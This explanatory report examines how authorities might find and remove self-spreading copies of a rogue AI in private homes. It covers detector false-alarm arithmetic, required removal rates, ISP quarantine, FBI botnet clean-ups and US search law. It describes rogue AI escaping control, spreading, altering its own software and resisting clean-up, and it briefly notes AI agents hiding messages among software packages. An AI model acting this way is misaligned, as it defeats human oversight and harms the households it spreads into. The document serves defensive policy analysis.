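Nobody has run a large search for rogue AI in people's homes, so the error rates of such a search are unknown, but it is still possible to calculate how low they would have to be. Homes that host a copy would be rare, at least at first, and the share of alarms that are false would depend on that rarity as much as on the quality of the detector.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

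Suppose a country has 100 million homes, and 10,000 of them host a copy of a rogue AI. A detector finds 99 percent of the copies and wrongly flags one clean home in 1,000. It produces 9,900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Only 9 percent of its alerts are right, even though it classifies 99.9 percent of all homes correctly.

Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. In words, the chance that a flagged home hosts a copy is the share of homes that both host a copy and trigger an alert, divided by the share of all homes that trigger an alert. In symbols:

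P(copy | alert) = P(copy) × P(alert | copy) ÷ [P(copy) × P(alert | copy) + P(no copy) × P(alert | no copy)]

Here P(alert | copy) is the probability that a home with a copy triggers an alert. In the example, the rule gives 0.0001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001), or 0.09. The next table shows the percentage of alerts that are right for other numbers of copies and other false positive rates, if the detector still finds 99 percent of the copies:

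| Homes with a copy | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

A detector that is nearly useless early in an outbreak can be quite good later, as more homes host copies, but by then the search is less likely to succeed. If no home hosts a copy, every alert is false, and a detector with a 0.1 percent false positive rate flags 100,000 households out of 100 million. That may be the situation today, since no case of an escaped model has been publicly confirmed.

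A false positive rate of even 0.1 percent would be hard to achieve for a detector that looks for inference. If it scanned about 100 million households and flagged a million that lawfully run their own models, those alone would give it a false positive rate of 1 percent.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector checks each home. If it checked daily, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent per check and errors that fell at random, about 31 percent of clean homes would trigger at least one false alert within a year. In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated in the same unusual households, which would spare most people but put those households under suspicion repeatedly.

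### Alarms that people stop reading

People often ignore how rare a thing is when they judge a test for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to software that looks for computer break-ins. He imagined a network of a few dozen computers that logs a million entries a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, would leave traces in 20 of the million.

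If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson expected that the network's security officer would learn to ignore such alarms, including the real ones. He knew of no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

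Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times too high. Those that looked for unusual behaviour did worst, while some that looked for known attacks came close to the target. The tests are more than 25 years old, and today's detectors may do much better, but the same arithmetic still applies. It is a reason to check for known control servers or files rather than search for households that behave oddly.

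### What a second test adds

A second test can improve these numbers enormously. The effect is easiest to see in odds, the number of infected homes for each clean one:

odds after an alert = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

In the example, the odds that a home hosts a copy start at 1 to 9,999. The detection rate divided by the false positive rate is 990, so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 10. A second test that is just as accurate multiplies them by 990 again, to about 98 to 1. Of the homes that both tests flag, 9,801 host a copy and about 100 are clean, so 99 percent of the final alerts are correct. Requiring both tests to flag a home also raises the number of missed copies from 100 to 199.

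This calculation assumes the tests are independent, meaning a clean home flagged by the first is no more likely than any other clean home to be flagged by the second. Suppose the first test looks for a graphics card that works through the night and the second for a language model in memory. A student's coding assistant would trigger both. If 90,000 of the 100,000 false alerts came from people who lawfully run models, and the second test also flagged 99 percent of those people, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 9.0 to 9.9 percent.

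Adding a third sign of inference would help just as little. A useful second test has to detect something hobbyists rarely do, such as trying to log in to strangers' devices or contacting a known control server. But that test might miss a rogue AI that avoids such activity.

Waiting can also serve as a second test of an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines policies that wait before responding, as a middle way between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting does little harm if the intruder stays on one machine, but if copies double every three days, each copy becomes about five after a week.

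### Copies the search misses

After the detector in the example has checked every home once, a home without an alert has about a one-in-a-million chance of hosting a copy. That would reassure any one family, but 100 copies would remain in the country. If they doubled every three days, there would be 10,000 again in about 20 days.

To shrink the outbreak, investigators have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. If the number of copies doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each day. If investigators remove a fraction r of the live copies each day, then

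copies tomorrow = copies today × 2^(1/T) × (1 − r)

The number falls only if

r > 1 − 2^(−1/T)

The value of r has to exceed 50 percent if the number of copies doubles daily, about 21 percent if it doubles every three days, 9 percent if it doubles weekly and 2.3 percent if it doubles every 30 days.

False alerts make it harder to stop a rogue AI from spreading. If 10,000 copies double every three days, about 2,600 new ones appear in a day, and investigators have to remove at least that many just to keep the number steady. If only 9 percent of alerts are right, they would have to check about 29,000 flagged homes every day.

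Periodic complete checks could replace daily removal if they were frequent enough. They would have to take place at least every 20 days if each one found and removed 99 percent of copies, and at least every three days if each found and removed half. Yearly checks would do almost nothing against a model that spreads this fast.

The formula assumes constant growth, but growth should slow as the worm runs out of devices it can infect. Once half of the vulnerable devices host a copy, roughly half of all infection attempts reach a device that already has one, and the required daily removal falls from 21 to about 11 percent. By then, the outbreak is already very large. The three-day doubling time is only an illustration of Anthropic's forecast that copies would double every few days, and nobody has measured it in real homes.

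The formula also assumes that cleaned devices stay clean. If another infected device in the home reinfected half of them within a day, investigators would have to remove 41 percent of the live copies daily instead of 21 percent. The worm can also reinfect any device that still has the same weakness, so investigators can't stop while any copy survives.

Another assumption is that every copy is equally easy to find. Suppose a tenth of the copies are on TV boxes that no scanner covers, and these copies can keep spreading from box to box. Investigators could then remove every copy from phones and laptops without stopping the growth. The overall detection rate would be high at first and then fall as the hidden copies became a larger share of the total.

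A 99 percent detection rate may be optimistic. Axelsson describes an evaluation for the American defence research agency DARPA in which detection rates fell sharply for previously unseen attacks. Engineers can make a detector more sensitive, but it will then usually flag more clean homes. A rogue AI could also spread more slowly to avoid notice, which would lower the fraction of copies investigators need to remove each day but make each copy harder to find.

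### Measured errors in message scanning

The closest real example of such a search is the scanning of private messages for child abuse material. The European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025) evaluates voluntary scanning in the EU and gives 2024 error rates of 0.54 percent at Google, 0.12 percent at Meta and 13 percent at the social network Yubo.

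These figures are shares of the items that the companies flagged or acted on, so they are comparable to the 91 percent of alerts that were wrong in the example above, not to its false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The companies also counted errors differently. At Google, human reviewers did not confirm 10 of 1,834 files that the software had matched to a list. Meta counted about 1,800 reversed decisions among 1.5 million items, so its figure leaves out mistakes that nobody successfully challenged. Yubo's figure is the share of cases flagged as grooming on which its moderators took no action.

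Google's error rate can be low because list matching makes extremely few mistakes per file. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would have wrongly flagged 9.6 million. The Commission cites a false positive rate of one in 50 billion for some tools, but warns that the rate depends on how a company configures them. LinkedIn processed more than 24 million images and videos from the EU that year and found one abuse image.

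Because lists of weights are easy to evade, most searches for rogue AI would need a classifier, like the one Yubo uses to recognise grooming. About 87 percent of Yubo's flags were right, but that share depends on how common grooming is among the conversations it checks. If grooming were 100 times rarer and the classifier stayed the same, only about 6 percent would be right.

### False reports and reports of legal material

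Police figures seem to show much higher error rates. In 2024, German police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC, the American clearing house, and considered 106,353 of them, or 52 percent, relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint release by Germany's interior ministry, federal police and abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In 2023, they considered 89,336 of 180,287 reports relevant, according to a government paper published by the Bundestag (2025).

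The BKA, Germany's federal police, labelled 48 percent of the reports in 2024 "not criminally relevant". That is a legal judgement and does not mean they were all false alarms. A scanner may have correctly recognised a picture that breaks American law or a company's rules but is legal in Germany. Some of these reports may also have been mistakes, but the published totals do not separate the two.

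Figures from the later steps are just as easy to misread. BKA president Holger Münch said the agency forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times from the 2024 reports, according to heise's *Sexual abuse*. The other 190,000 weren't necessarily false. In Sweden, one police case can combine several company reports about the same user, according to the Commission's evaluation, and a German report may be correct but give the police too little information to identify anyone. In September 2026, the far-right AfD asked in a parliamentary question how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*).

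The German totals also cover more than the scanning of private messages. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, writes that after the EU's legal exception for such scanning lapsed in April, the BKA still received over 10,000 reports a month. Many of them may come from public posts or stored files, or some companies may have kept scanning messages. In either case, the 52 percent figure can't be used as an accuracy rate for message scanning.

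Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The police confirmed 852, or 20 percent, as abuse material and classed 471, or 11 percent, as false positives. The rest were in neither group, so it would be wrong to say that 80 percent were false. The council also found that the police kept data about people after the reports against them had turned out to be false.

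The Commission concludes that its data are insufficient to settle whether the scanning is proportionate, but it sees no sign that the scanning is disproportionate and points to thousands of identified children. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, objects that the EU should not make an exception to fundamental rights permanent on such weak evidence. Both accept that the data are poor, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. A search for rogue AI would begin with even less evidence, because it has no record of successful detections.

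### What a wrong report can cost

In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* wrote about a San Francisco father whose toddler had a swollen groin. A nurse asked for photos for a doctor to review before a video appointment. The father's phone copied the photos to his Google account, where a classifier flagged them, and Google closed the account and reported him. The police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos from Google before concluding that he had committed no crime.

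He had lost his emails, contacts, family photos and phone number, which all depended on his Google account. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him. Hill found a father in Texas with a similar story, and the police cleared him too.

The classifier had found the kind of picture it was built to find, but it couldn't recognise the medical purpose. A scanner that correctly finds a language model on a student's computer could similarly fail to recognise why it is there. A human reviewer might not correct the mistake, as Google's reviewers had also looked at the San Francisco case.

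It is unclear how often such cases occur. Meta's users appealed decisions on about 76,900 items in the EU in 2024, and the company reversed about 1,800 of them. The Commission declines to draw conclusions from the appeals because the companies did not explain why they restored content. Some innocent people may have lost their appeals, and others may never have appealed because they were ashamed or did not know how.

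## From an alert to a private home: identifying, searching and cleaning devices

An alert from a network search usually contains little more than an internet address and a time. To remove a rogue AI, investigators have to find out whose connection it was, identify the device that triggered the alert, and either persuade the owner to clean it or change it without asking. They learn more about the home at each stage, even if the alert was false.

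### From an address to a household

Normally only the internet provider can match an IP address to a customer. A provider that raised the alert can check its own logs. American police can usually get the customer's name, street address and payment details with a subpoena, a written demand that no judge has to approve in advance. These records attach a name to the suspicious activity but don't show what the household does online.

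The provider also needs the exact time of the activity and, for a shared IP address, the port number. Reports by Britain's former interception commissioner describe police going to the homes of innocent people after somebody mistyped an IP address or a time.

Looking up an IP address in a commercial location database instead of asking the internet provider can produce an even larger error. Kashmir Hill reported in 2016 that one such database had placed more than 600 million IP addresses at a farm in Kansas, because it assigned a point near the centre of the United States to any address it could trace only to the country. Police and federal agents had been coming to the farm for years.

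### Which device it is, and who gets the message

Synthient has a web page where people can check whether it has seen Kimwolf infections at their home's public IP address. It also publishes a list of the TV boxes most common in that botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) recommends both and advises owners of a listed box to unplug it. Owners can check the label on their box against the list without telling anyone what else is in the house.

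The list doesn't help if the source is an app on a well-known brand of television. Spur, a company that tracks proxies, found that 42 percent of the apps available for LG's smart TVs, and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's, contained code that rents out the owner's internet connection. These are shares of the apps available, not of the televisions that have them installed.

Someone who logs in to the router can narrow the search further, as the engineer at Blue Stream Fiber did. But the router also lists the other devices in the home and often shows when each one connects. Device names may reveal a child's tablet, a baby monitor or a medical device. If the suspected device is a laptop, its traffic may show that it is active at night but not which program is responsible. An investigator needs the owner's help or access to the laptop itself to identify the program.

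The provider normally sends a warning to whoever pays the bill, who may be a landlord, a parent or a controlling partner. A warning that somebody in the home seems to be running an AI model could reveal a lodger's legal activity to a person they particularly wanted to keep it from.

### What notices and quarantine achieve

Providers can also quarantine a customer, who can then reach only a warning page and a few approved sites, such as those with cleaning tools, until they deal with the problem. Providers generally do this under their contracts, without a court order.

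In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues measured the effect of quarantine and email warnings on 220 customers whose devices had Mirai, malware that infects cameras, routers and similar equipment. Quarantine removed 92 percent of the infections within 14 days. Customers who received only an email did no better than a control group that received no warning. Between 58 and 74 percent of infections disappeared in that control group and in two other networks where no warnings were sent.

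Mirai stays in a device's working memory, so a restart removes it, which probably explains many of these spontaneous recoveries. A model's weights would normally be in storage and survive a restart. The study is good evidence that people respond to quarantine, but the 92 percent figure may be too optimistic for a rogue AI.

Quarantine can work without being harsh. In *Let Me Out!* (2018), Çetin and colleagues examined 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers, who could release themselves the first two times they were quarantined. About two-thirds did so, and 71 percent of those who released themselves from their first quarantine had removed the infection.

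At a steady pace, removing 92 percent of infections in 14 days means removing about 16.5 percent of those remaining each day. That is less than the 21 percent needed to stop copies that double every three days. But quarantine also keeps a copy from reaching other homes before anyone removes it, so it could slow an outbreak more than this comparison suggests. The copy could still spread to other devices in the same home.

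In a quarantine, the whole household loses its normal connection, including anyone who works from home or makes phone calls over the internet. If only 9 percent of alerts were right, about ten of every 11 quarantined homes would be clean. A hobbyist in one of those homes would have no infection to remove, so to end the quarantine they would have to convince customer support that the model was theirs.

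### Japan's tests of private devices

Japan looks for weak devices before anyone reports an infection. Its NOTICE programme began on 20 February 2019 as a project of the communications ministry, internet providers and NICT, a state research institute. NICT scans Japan's IPv4 addresses for internet-connected devices and tries to log in with several hundred common or factory-set username and password combinations. If one works, the customer's internet provider warns them.

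Logging in to a stranger's device with a guessed password is normally a crime in Japan, so parliament amended the law governing NICT in 2018 to allow these tests for five years, and later extended the permission. NICT learns that a device exists, often what kind it is, and whether its password is weak. The internet provider identifies the customer, and the owner decides what to do.

According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the programme covered about 110 million IP addresses at 50 providers in fiscal 2019. In a recent survey, about 100,000 of the addresses let the testers enter a username and password. Logins succeeded at 2,249 addresses over the year, or about one for every 49,000 covered.

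*Investigation of Abuse Risk* (2024), a Japanese paper on devices with weak passwords, reports that later surveys found 10,000 or more vulnerable devices in some months. The paper says these devices probably don't have Mirai yet, because Mirai closes the entrance it came through to keep out rival malware. A rogue AI could do the same. NOTICE's password test is therefore better at preventing infections than at finding them, and it can't reach a TV box that accepts no connections from outside the home.

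Critics objected to the programme on grounds of privacy and citizens' rights. Technology Decisions' *Japan to test for vulnerable IoT devices* reports that NICT replied that testers would not intrude on any device and would collect only what the survey required, under strict controls. That promise is hard to reconcile with successfully logging in to a device, even if the tester then leaves without looking at anything. NICT advertised the programme with posters on public transport and in appliance shops but didn't tell individual owners in advance that it would test their devices, as Infosec Institute's *Japan's IoT scanning project looks for vulnerable IoT devices* notes.

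The programme has also grown. *Security of Certified Devices as Seen in IoT Surveys* (Eto, 2025), a Japanese presentation, lists tasks added in fiscal 2024, including searches for outdated software and for devices that are already infected. The search for infected devices found as many as 1,011 on a single day in April 2025. Ninety-six providers and ten device makers were taking part by 2026, according to the Japanese slides *IoT Keeps Growing, So Why Can't Security Keep Up?* (Takashima, 2026). A test of passwords has become a broader survey of people's devices, though legislators approved the wider role, so this isn't mission creep in the strict sense.

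### Changing private machines by remote command

American investigators have gone further than warning people. With warrants from federal courts, the FBI has repeatedly changed software or settings on machines whose owners had done nothing wrong and didn't know it was happening. The Justice Department has announced at least these operations:

| Date | Target | Machines | What the FBI or its partners did |
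|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Hackers' scripts on Microsoft Exchange mail servers | Hundreds in the US | Copied and deleted the scripts |
| December 2023 | KV Botnet, used by the Chinese group Volt Typhoon | Hundreds of US routers | Deleted malware and blocked its connections |
| January 2024 | Botnet used by Russian military intelligence | Hundreds of routers | Copied and deleted stolen and malicious files, changed firewall settings |
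| September 2024 | Botnet used by the Chinese group Flax Typhoon | Botnet of over 200,000 devices worldwide | Sent commands that disabled the malware |
| August 2024 to January 2025 | PlugX, used by the Chinese group Mustang Panda | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Made the malware delete itself |
| April 2026 | Russian military intelligence's access to TP-Link routers | Routers in more than 23 states | Collected evidence and reset settings |
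| November 2026 | Gootloader, used by ransomware gangs | More than 100 servers | Removed the malware |

The mail servers in the 2021 operation mostly belonged to organisations, not households. Hackers had left web shells on them, small scripts that let an outsider send the server commands. Microsoft and the government had published warnings and tools, but hundreds of web shells remained. An affidavit attached to *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (Lowery and McIntyre, 2021) argues that most remaining victims were unlikely to remove the web shells, because the files were hard to find or the victims lacked the skill. FBI staff entered each web shell's password, copied the script as evidence and told the server to delete it. According to the Justice Department (2021), they didn't fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware.

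The router operation used the KV Botnet's own commands, which a clean router would not receive or respond to, according to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*. This gave investigators an unusually good second test, so they were unlikely to enter a clean router by mistake. They collected the internet addresses and port numbers that each infected router used, and those of the machines that sent it commands. The FBI promised to take no content and tested its method on the affected models. Outsiders can't fully check the method because some of the steps are blacked out in the published affidavit.

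PlugX is malware that infects Windows computers and spreads on USB drives. French police had gained access to the server that this version contacted, and the FBI worked with them to send PlugX's built-in self-delete command to American machines. The Justice Department says many of the infected machines were home computers. Because infected computers contacted the server themselves, the FBI could clean a laptop behind a home router without learning which device it was or what else was in the house.

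In the April 2026 operation, the FBI replaced settings that had sent people's domain lookups to Russian servers. The Justice Department says it did not collect the content of legitimate users' communications, and that owners could undo the changes. The FBI went further in the January 2024 operation, copying stolen files as well as malicious ones. Even a narrow clean-up can therefore bring one victim's documents into an investigation of another victim's router.

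Owners learned of these operations afterwards. The FBI asked to delay notice by up to 30 days in the mail-server case and up to 60 in the router case, because early publicity could have let the hackers change their malware. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the FBI asked to delay notice under the ninth PlugX warrant until 11 January 2025. The first warrant began on 28 August 2024, so some owners may have waited more than four months.

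The FBI usually sends the notice to the internet provider with a copy of the warrant and asks the provider to pass it on. This protects privacy because the FBI needs only the customer's IP address, not their name. But the department's announcements don't report how many customers received a notice. When the owners of mail servers had public contact details, the FBI emailed them from an official account. Some recipients may well have thought the message was a scam, since it said the FBI had deleted a file from their server.

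### What remained and what returned

The KV Botnet's operators reacted within days, contacting 3,045 devices between 8 and 11 December 2023 to rebuild the network, according to *KV-botnet*, a report by Lumen's research unit, Black Lotus Labs. The report gives a reinfection rate of about 21 percent, but this is the share of those devices that interacted with the attackers' server on more than one day. It doesn't show how many routers were reinfected after the FBI cleaned them. Lumen blocked the botnet's replacement servers, and by the end of January the main part of the botnet appeared dead.

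The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warned that restarting a router would undo the protection and leave the router open to reinfection unless the owner took other precautions. These routers were too old to receive security updates from their makers, so the lasting remedy was to buy a new one.

A sister network called JDY, which the FBI probably hadn't targeted, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by January 2024. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reports that the network has since grown back to more than 1,500, most of them in the United States. The Justice Department (2024) announced that it had neutralised a Russian unit's botnet, but the same unit was also behind the compromised TP-Link routers in 2026.

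PlugX shows how hard it is to tell when a clean-up is complete. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted its server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of computers and networks cleaned. One computer can use many addresses over time, so the gap doesn't mean that nine-tenths remained infected. Still, the FBI told the court in December that many infected computers remained, and the last warrant expired on 3 January. SecurityWeek points out that the self-delete command also couldn't reach offline computers or USB drives that nobody had plugged in.

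National borders also limit clean-ups. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aime and Meslay (2024) of the French security firm Sekoia proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities decide whether to clean machines on their own networks. This respects national law, but infected machines in a country that declines can still spread the infection elsewhere.

### NetNut and the limits of cutting off control

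On 2 July 2026 the FBI and IRS criminal investigators seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut, a residential proxy service. Security firms had connected it to Popa, a botnet of at least 2 million home devices. NetNut's owner, the Israeli company Alarum, disputed the firms' findings, and NetNut has said it obtains users' consent. AIMultiple notes that no court has tested the allegations.

The seizure cut devices off from the servers that controlled them, but left the proxy software on people's televisions. Google's Play Protect software automatically disabled apps known to contain NetNut's code, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). Google didn't need a warrant to do this, but it couldn't do it on the many cheap boxes that lack Play Protect.

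Google believes the joint action reduced the number of devices available to NetNut by millions. Qurium's *#Op NutCracker* reports a sharp fall in traffic but says major parts of the infrastructure were still running, mainly in European data centres. Google expects some recovery. After Google disrupted IPIDEA, the proxy company through which Kimwolf had spread, IPIDEA bought capacity from competitors and resold it.

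Seizing domains works only if the software depends on them. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes two Chinese spying systems that American authorities disrupted in September. Both had domain names written into their code. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since 2003, had no central point like this.

CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and other agencies, attacked the Sality botnet on 31 August. Each infected machine kept a list of others and checked it every 40 minutes, but couldn't verify their identities. CrowdStrike posed as infected machines and replaced the real entries with its own servers. Most infected machines were behind routers or firewalls and couldn't be contacted directly, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to make contact. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) puts the botnet at more than 15,000 machines.

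The operation isolated these machines but did not remove the malware, which keeps running. The machines now report to servers operated by CrowdStrike, a private company, giving it a continuing record of the infected machines' addresses. This record helps to warn the owners, but it also identifies thousands of poorly protected machines.

### When the software is a rogue AI

CrowdStrike could rely on Sality's operator being unable to change how the machines communicated, but a rogue AI might change its own software, as the Toronto worm sometimes did. It might also resist the clean-up. During the Flax Typhoon operation, somebody tried and failed to stop the FBI by flooding its clean-up system with traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*.

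In most of these operations the FBI could use commands the malware already accepted. A rogue AI might have no delete command and no control server that police could take over. Investigators would then have to break in through a security flaw or ask the device's manufacturer to send an update. Either method would give them much wider access than a self-delete command, and the maker of an uncertified TV box might not cooperate.

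Speed would be a problem too. The PlugX operation cleaned about 33 computers and networks a day, while 10,000 copies that doubled every three days would add about 2,600 in a day. More FBI staff wouldn't necessarily have made the PlugX operation faster, because it depended on infected computers contacting the server. Missing a few copies also matters more if they can spread by themselves. A weights file in a backup is harmless until something runs it, but an owner who restores the whole backup might also restart the agent program.

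Deleting the weights could harm a lawful user, because an intruder might use a model that the owner had already downloaded and perhaps spent months modifying. The FBI could promise not to touch legitimate files because it knew exactly which ones belonged to the malware. With a rogue AI, removing the agent program, its login keys and whatever starts it automatically would be safer than deleting the weights, but somebody has to examine how the computer is set up to identify them.

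If remote removal fails, police can take the device with a warrant or the owner's consent. Examiners usually copy the entire drive first so that they don't alter the original. For a family laptop, the copy includes photos, tax records and messages from people who have never used the laptop. A TV box holds less, though it may contain viewing histories and passwords.

Besides proof that the model was there, police would want the agent's logs, stolen credentials and lists of other machines, which could lead them to further copies. Some of this evidence may exist only in working memory, so an owner who follows the usual advice to unplug the device could destroy it. The rest could be in any folder under any name, just as OpenAI's agents left their messages among software packages. Examiners could limit themselves to the agent's files, as the FBI did when it copied only the web shells, but they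 might have to search the owner's private files to find out which files are the agent's.

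## What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so police normally need a warrant to copy an American family's drive without consent. To get one, officers must show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime, and must describe specifically what they will search and take. These requirements suit a search of one laptop, but a hunt for rogue AI would start with the electricity readings, connection records or traffic of many homes. Courts don't always treat collecting such data as a "search", and when they don't, the Fourth Amendment requires neither a warrant nor any suspicion.

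Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, the main test has been whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

### Heat and electricity

In 1992 a federal agent pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon from a car. Part of the roof and one wall were warmer than the rest, which suggested lamps for growing cannabis, and agents later found more than 100 plants inside. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the scan was a search. The government normally needs a warrant to learn details of a home's interior with a device that isn't in general public use, if officers could otherwise have learned them only by going in. So police can't drive down a street without a warrant and use a thermal camera to look for a graphics card that heats a spare room. It is less clear whether the rule weakens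 as such devices become common, and thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars.

Electricity readings raise a similar problem. Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electric utility and installed smart meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that collecting these readings was a search, because they reveal what happens inside the home. The court still found the search reasonable without a warrant, since the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. It warned that its conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. Checking the same readings for rogue AI would remove much of what made the collection reasonable, though no court has ruled on that.

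Police in Sacramento, California, have already searched whole neighbourhoods by power use. According to EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers brought the case, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) worked with police for more than a decade to search thousands of residents' smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing, without suspecting any of them beforehand. The police requested data for entire zip codes at a time, and SMUD gave them names, addresses and consumption figures. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) describes regular requests made on a form that SMUD had drafted, with the claim of an "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The court held that these disclosures broke a state law on the confidentiality of utility customers' data, and ordered SMUD to stop producing zip-code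 lists when there is no ongoing investigation.

This precedent is weaker than it may sound. The court rejected the claim under California's constitution and every claim against the city and its police chief. It was a trial court applying a California statute, so its decision binds no other state. EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* shows that the lawsuit had sought to require either a court order or a specific investigation into a particular property. If a worm were spreading in Sacramento, the police could cite an ongoing investigation and ask for the whole zip code's records again. A 400-watt cannabis lamp and a busy graphics card can look alike on a meter, so a list drawn up to find one would also be quite useful for finding the other.

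### Records that companies hold

Companies hold connection records, and for decades that was enough to put the records outside the Fourth Amendment. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police without a warrant had a telephone company record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Supreme Court ruled that they didn't need one because the suspect had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. The Court had ruled much the same way on bank records three years earlier. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states extended it to the addresses of the websites a person visits and the total volume of data an account sends and receives, which together are nearly everything a flow record contains.

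The Supreme Court has since made an exception for location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from a mobile company. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. The case began with a bank robbery in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the bank during a one-hour window. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

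Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which four others joined, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count. It also held that merely doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do" doesn't count as sharing private information with a company in a sense that lets the company pass it freely to the government. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that it was a search, but he asked instead whether the location history belonged to Chatrie as his "papers" or "effects".

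The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, leaving that question to a lower court. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have found at least the warrant's second and third stages unlawful, because the police chose for themselves whose data to look at more closely. Jackson pointed out that the police had first asked for fuller data on all 19 devices and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

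How far *Chatrie* protects flow records is open to argument. The government can say that internet addresses and traffic volumes resemble dialled telephone numbers, and Kagan's opinion did not overrule *Smith*. A subscriber can answer that using the internet unavoidably creates these records, that they cover everyone, and that they let the police look back to a time before they suspected anyone. All three points counted in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. The subscriber's case looks stronger for months of domain lookups, which can reveal an illness or a political affiliation, than for a single address and time. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people do with apps, but the majority did not go that far.

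If searching flow records does count as a search, the government would need a warrant that covers every subscriber to find a few. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), which is unrelated to the Maryland case, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that no such warrant can be valid for Google's location data. Google had to look through 592 million accounts to answer the request, and the court compared this to the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was written to abolish. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that probable cause to believe Google's database contained useful information was enough, but the Supreme Court adopted neither this looser standard nor the appeals court's view.

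If a model is in only 10,000 of 100 million homes, a provider's records would almost certainly contain some trace of it, but the chance that any particular home hosts a copy is one in 10,000. Courts refuse to attach a percentage to probable cause, yet it would be hard to say that a home is fairly likely to contain evidence because of an alert that is right 9 percent of the time. A second, independent test that raised the figure to 99 percent would probably satisfy a judge, so a better detector would make probable cause easier to establish as well as reduce false alarms.

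Congress has added protections that apply even where the Constitution doesn't. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, police can get a customer's name with a subpoena, but for connection logs they need a court order. The order must be based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause. The act doesn't stop internet providers from searching their own logs, but it forbids them to volunteer customer records to the government, with exceptions that include protecting the provider's own property and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury.

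### Intercepting traffic

Reading communications in transit is a crime under the Wiretap Act of 1968 unless an exception applies, and the ban covers private companies as well as the police. A court can authorise interception, but investigators must show probable cause of a listed crime and explain why ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work. An order lasts at most 30 days and covers particular lines or accounts, so a court could not use this procedure to authorise the interception of everybody's traffic.

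One exception lets a provider's staff intercept communications when necessary to run the service or protect the company's rights or property. Blue Stream Fiber probably stayed within this exception when it captured packets bound for Kimwolf's control servers, because the infected boxes were damaging its service. A provider that inspected all its customers' traffic to find a model sending a few hundred megabytes a day would have a weaker case, because such a model costs the provider almost nothing.

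Congress added another exception in 2001. It allows the government to intercept the communications of a "computer trespasser" if the computer's owner agrees. Investigators must have reason to think the messages are relevant to their investigation, and they may capture only what the trespasser sends or receives. This could work well for a family that asks the FBI to watch its infected laptop, but it can't support a general search, because each owner has to agree first.

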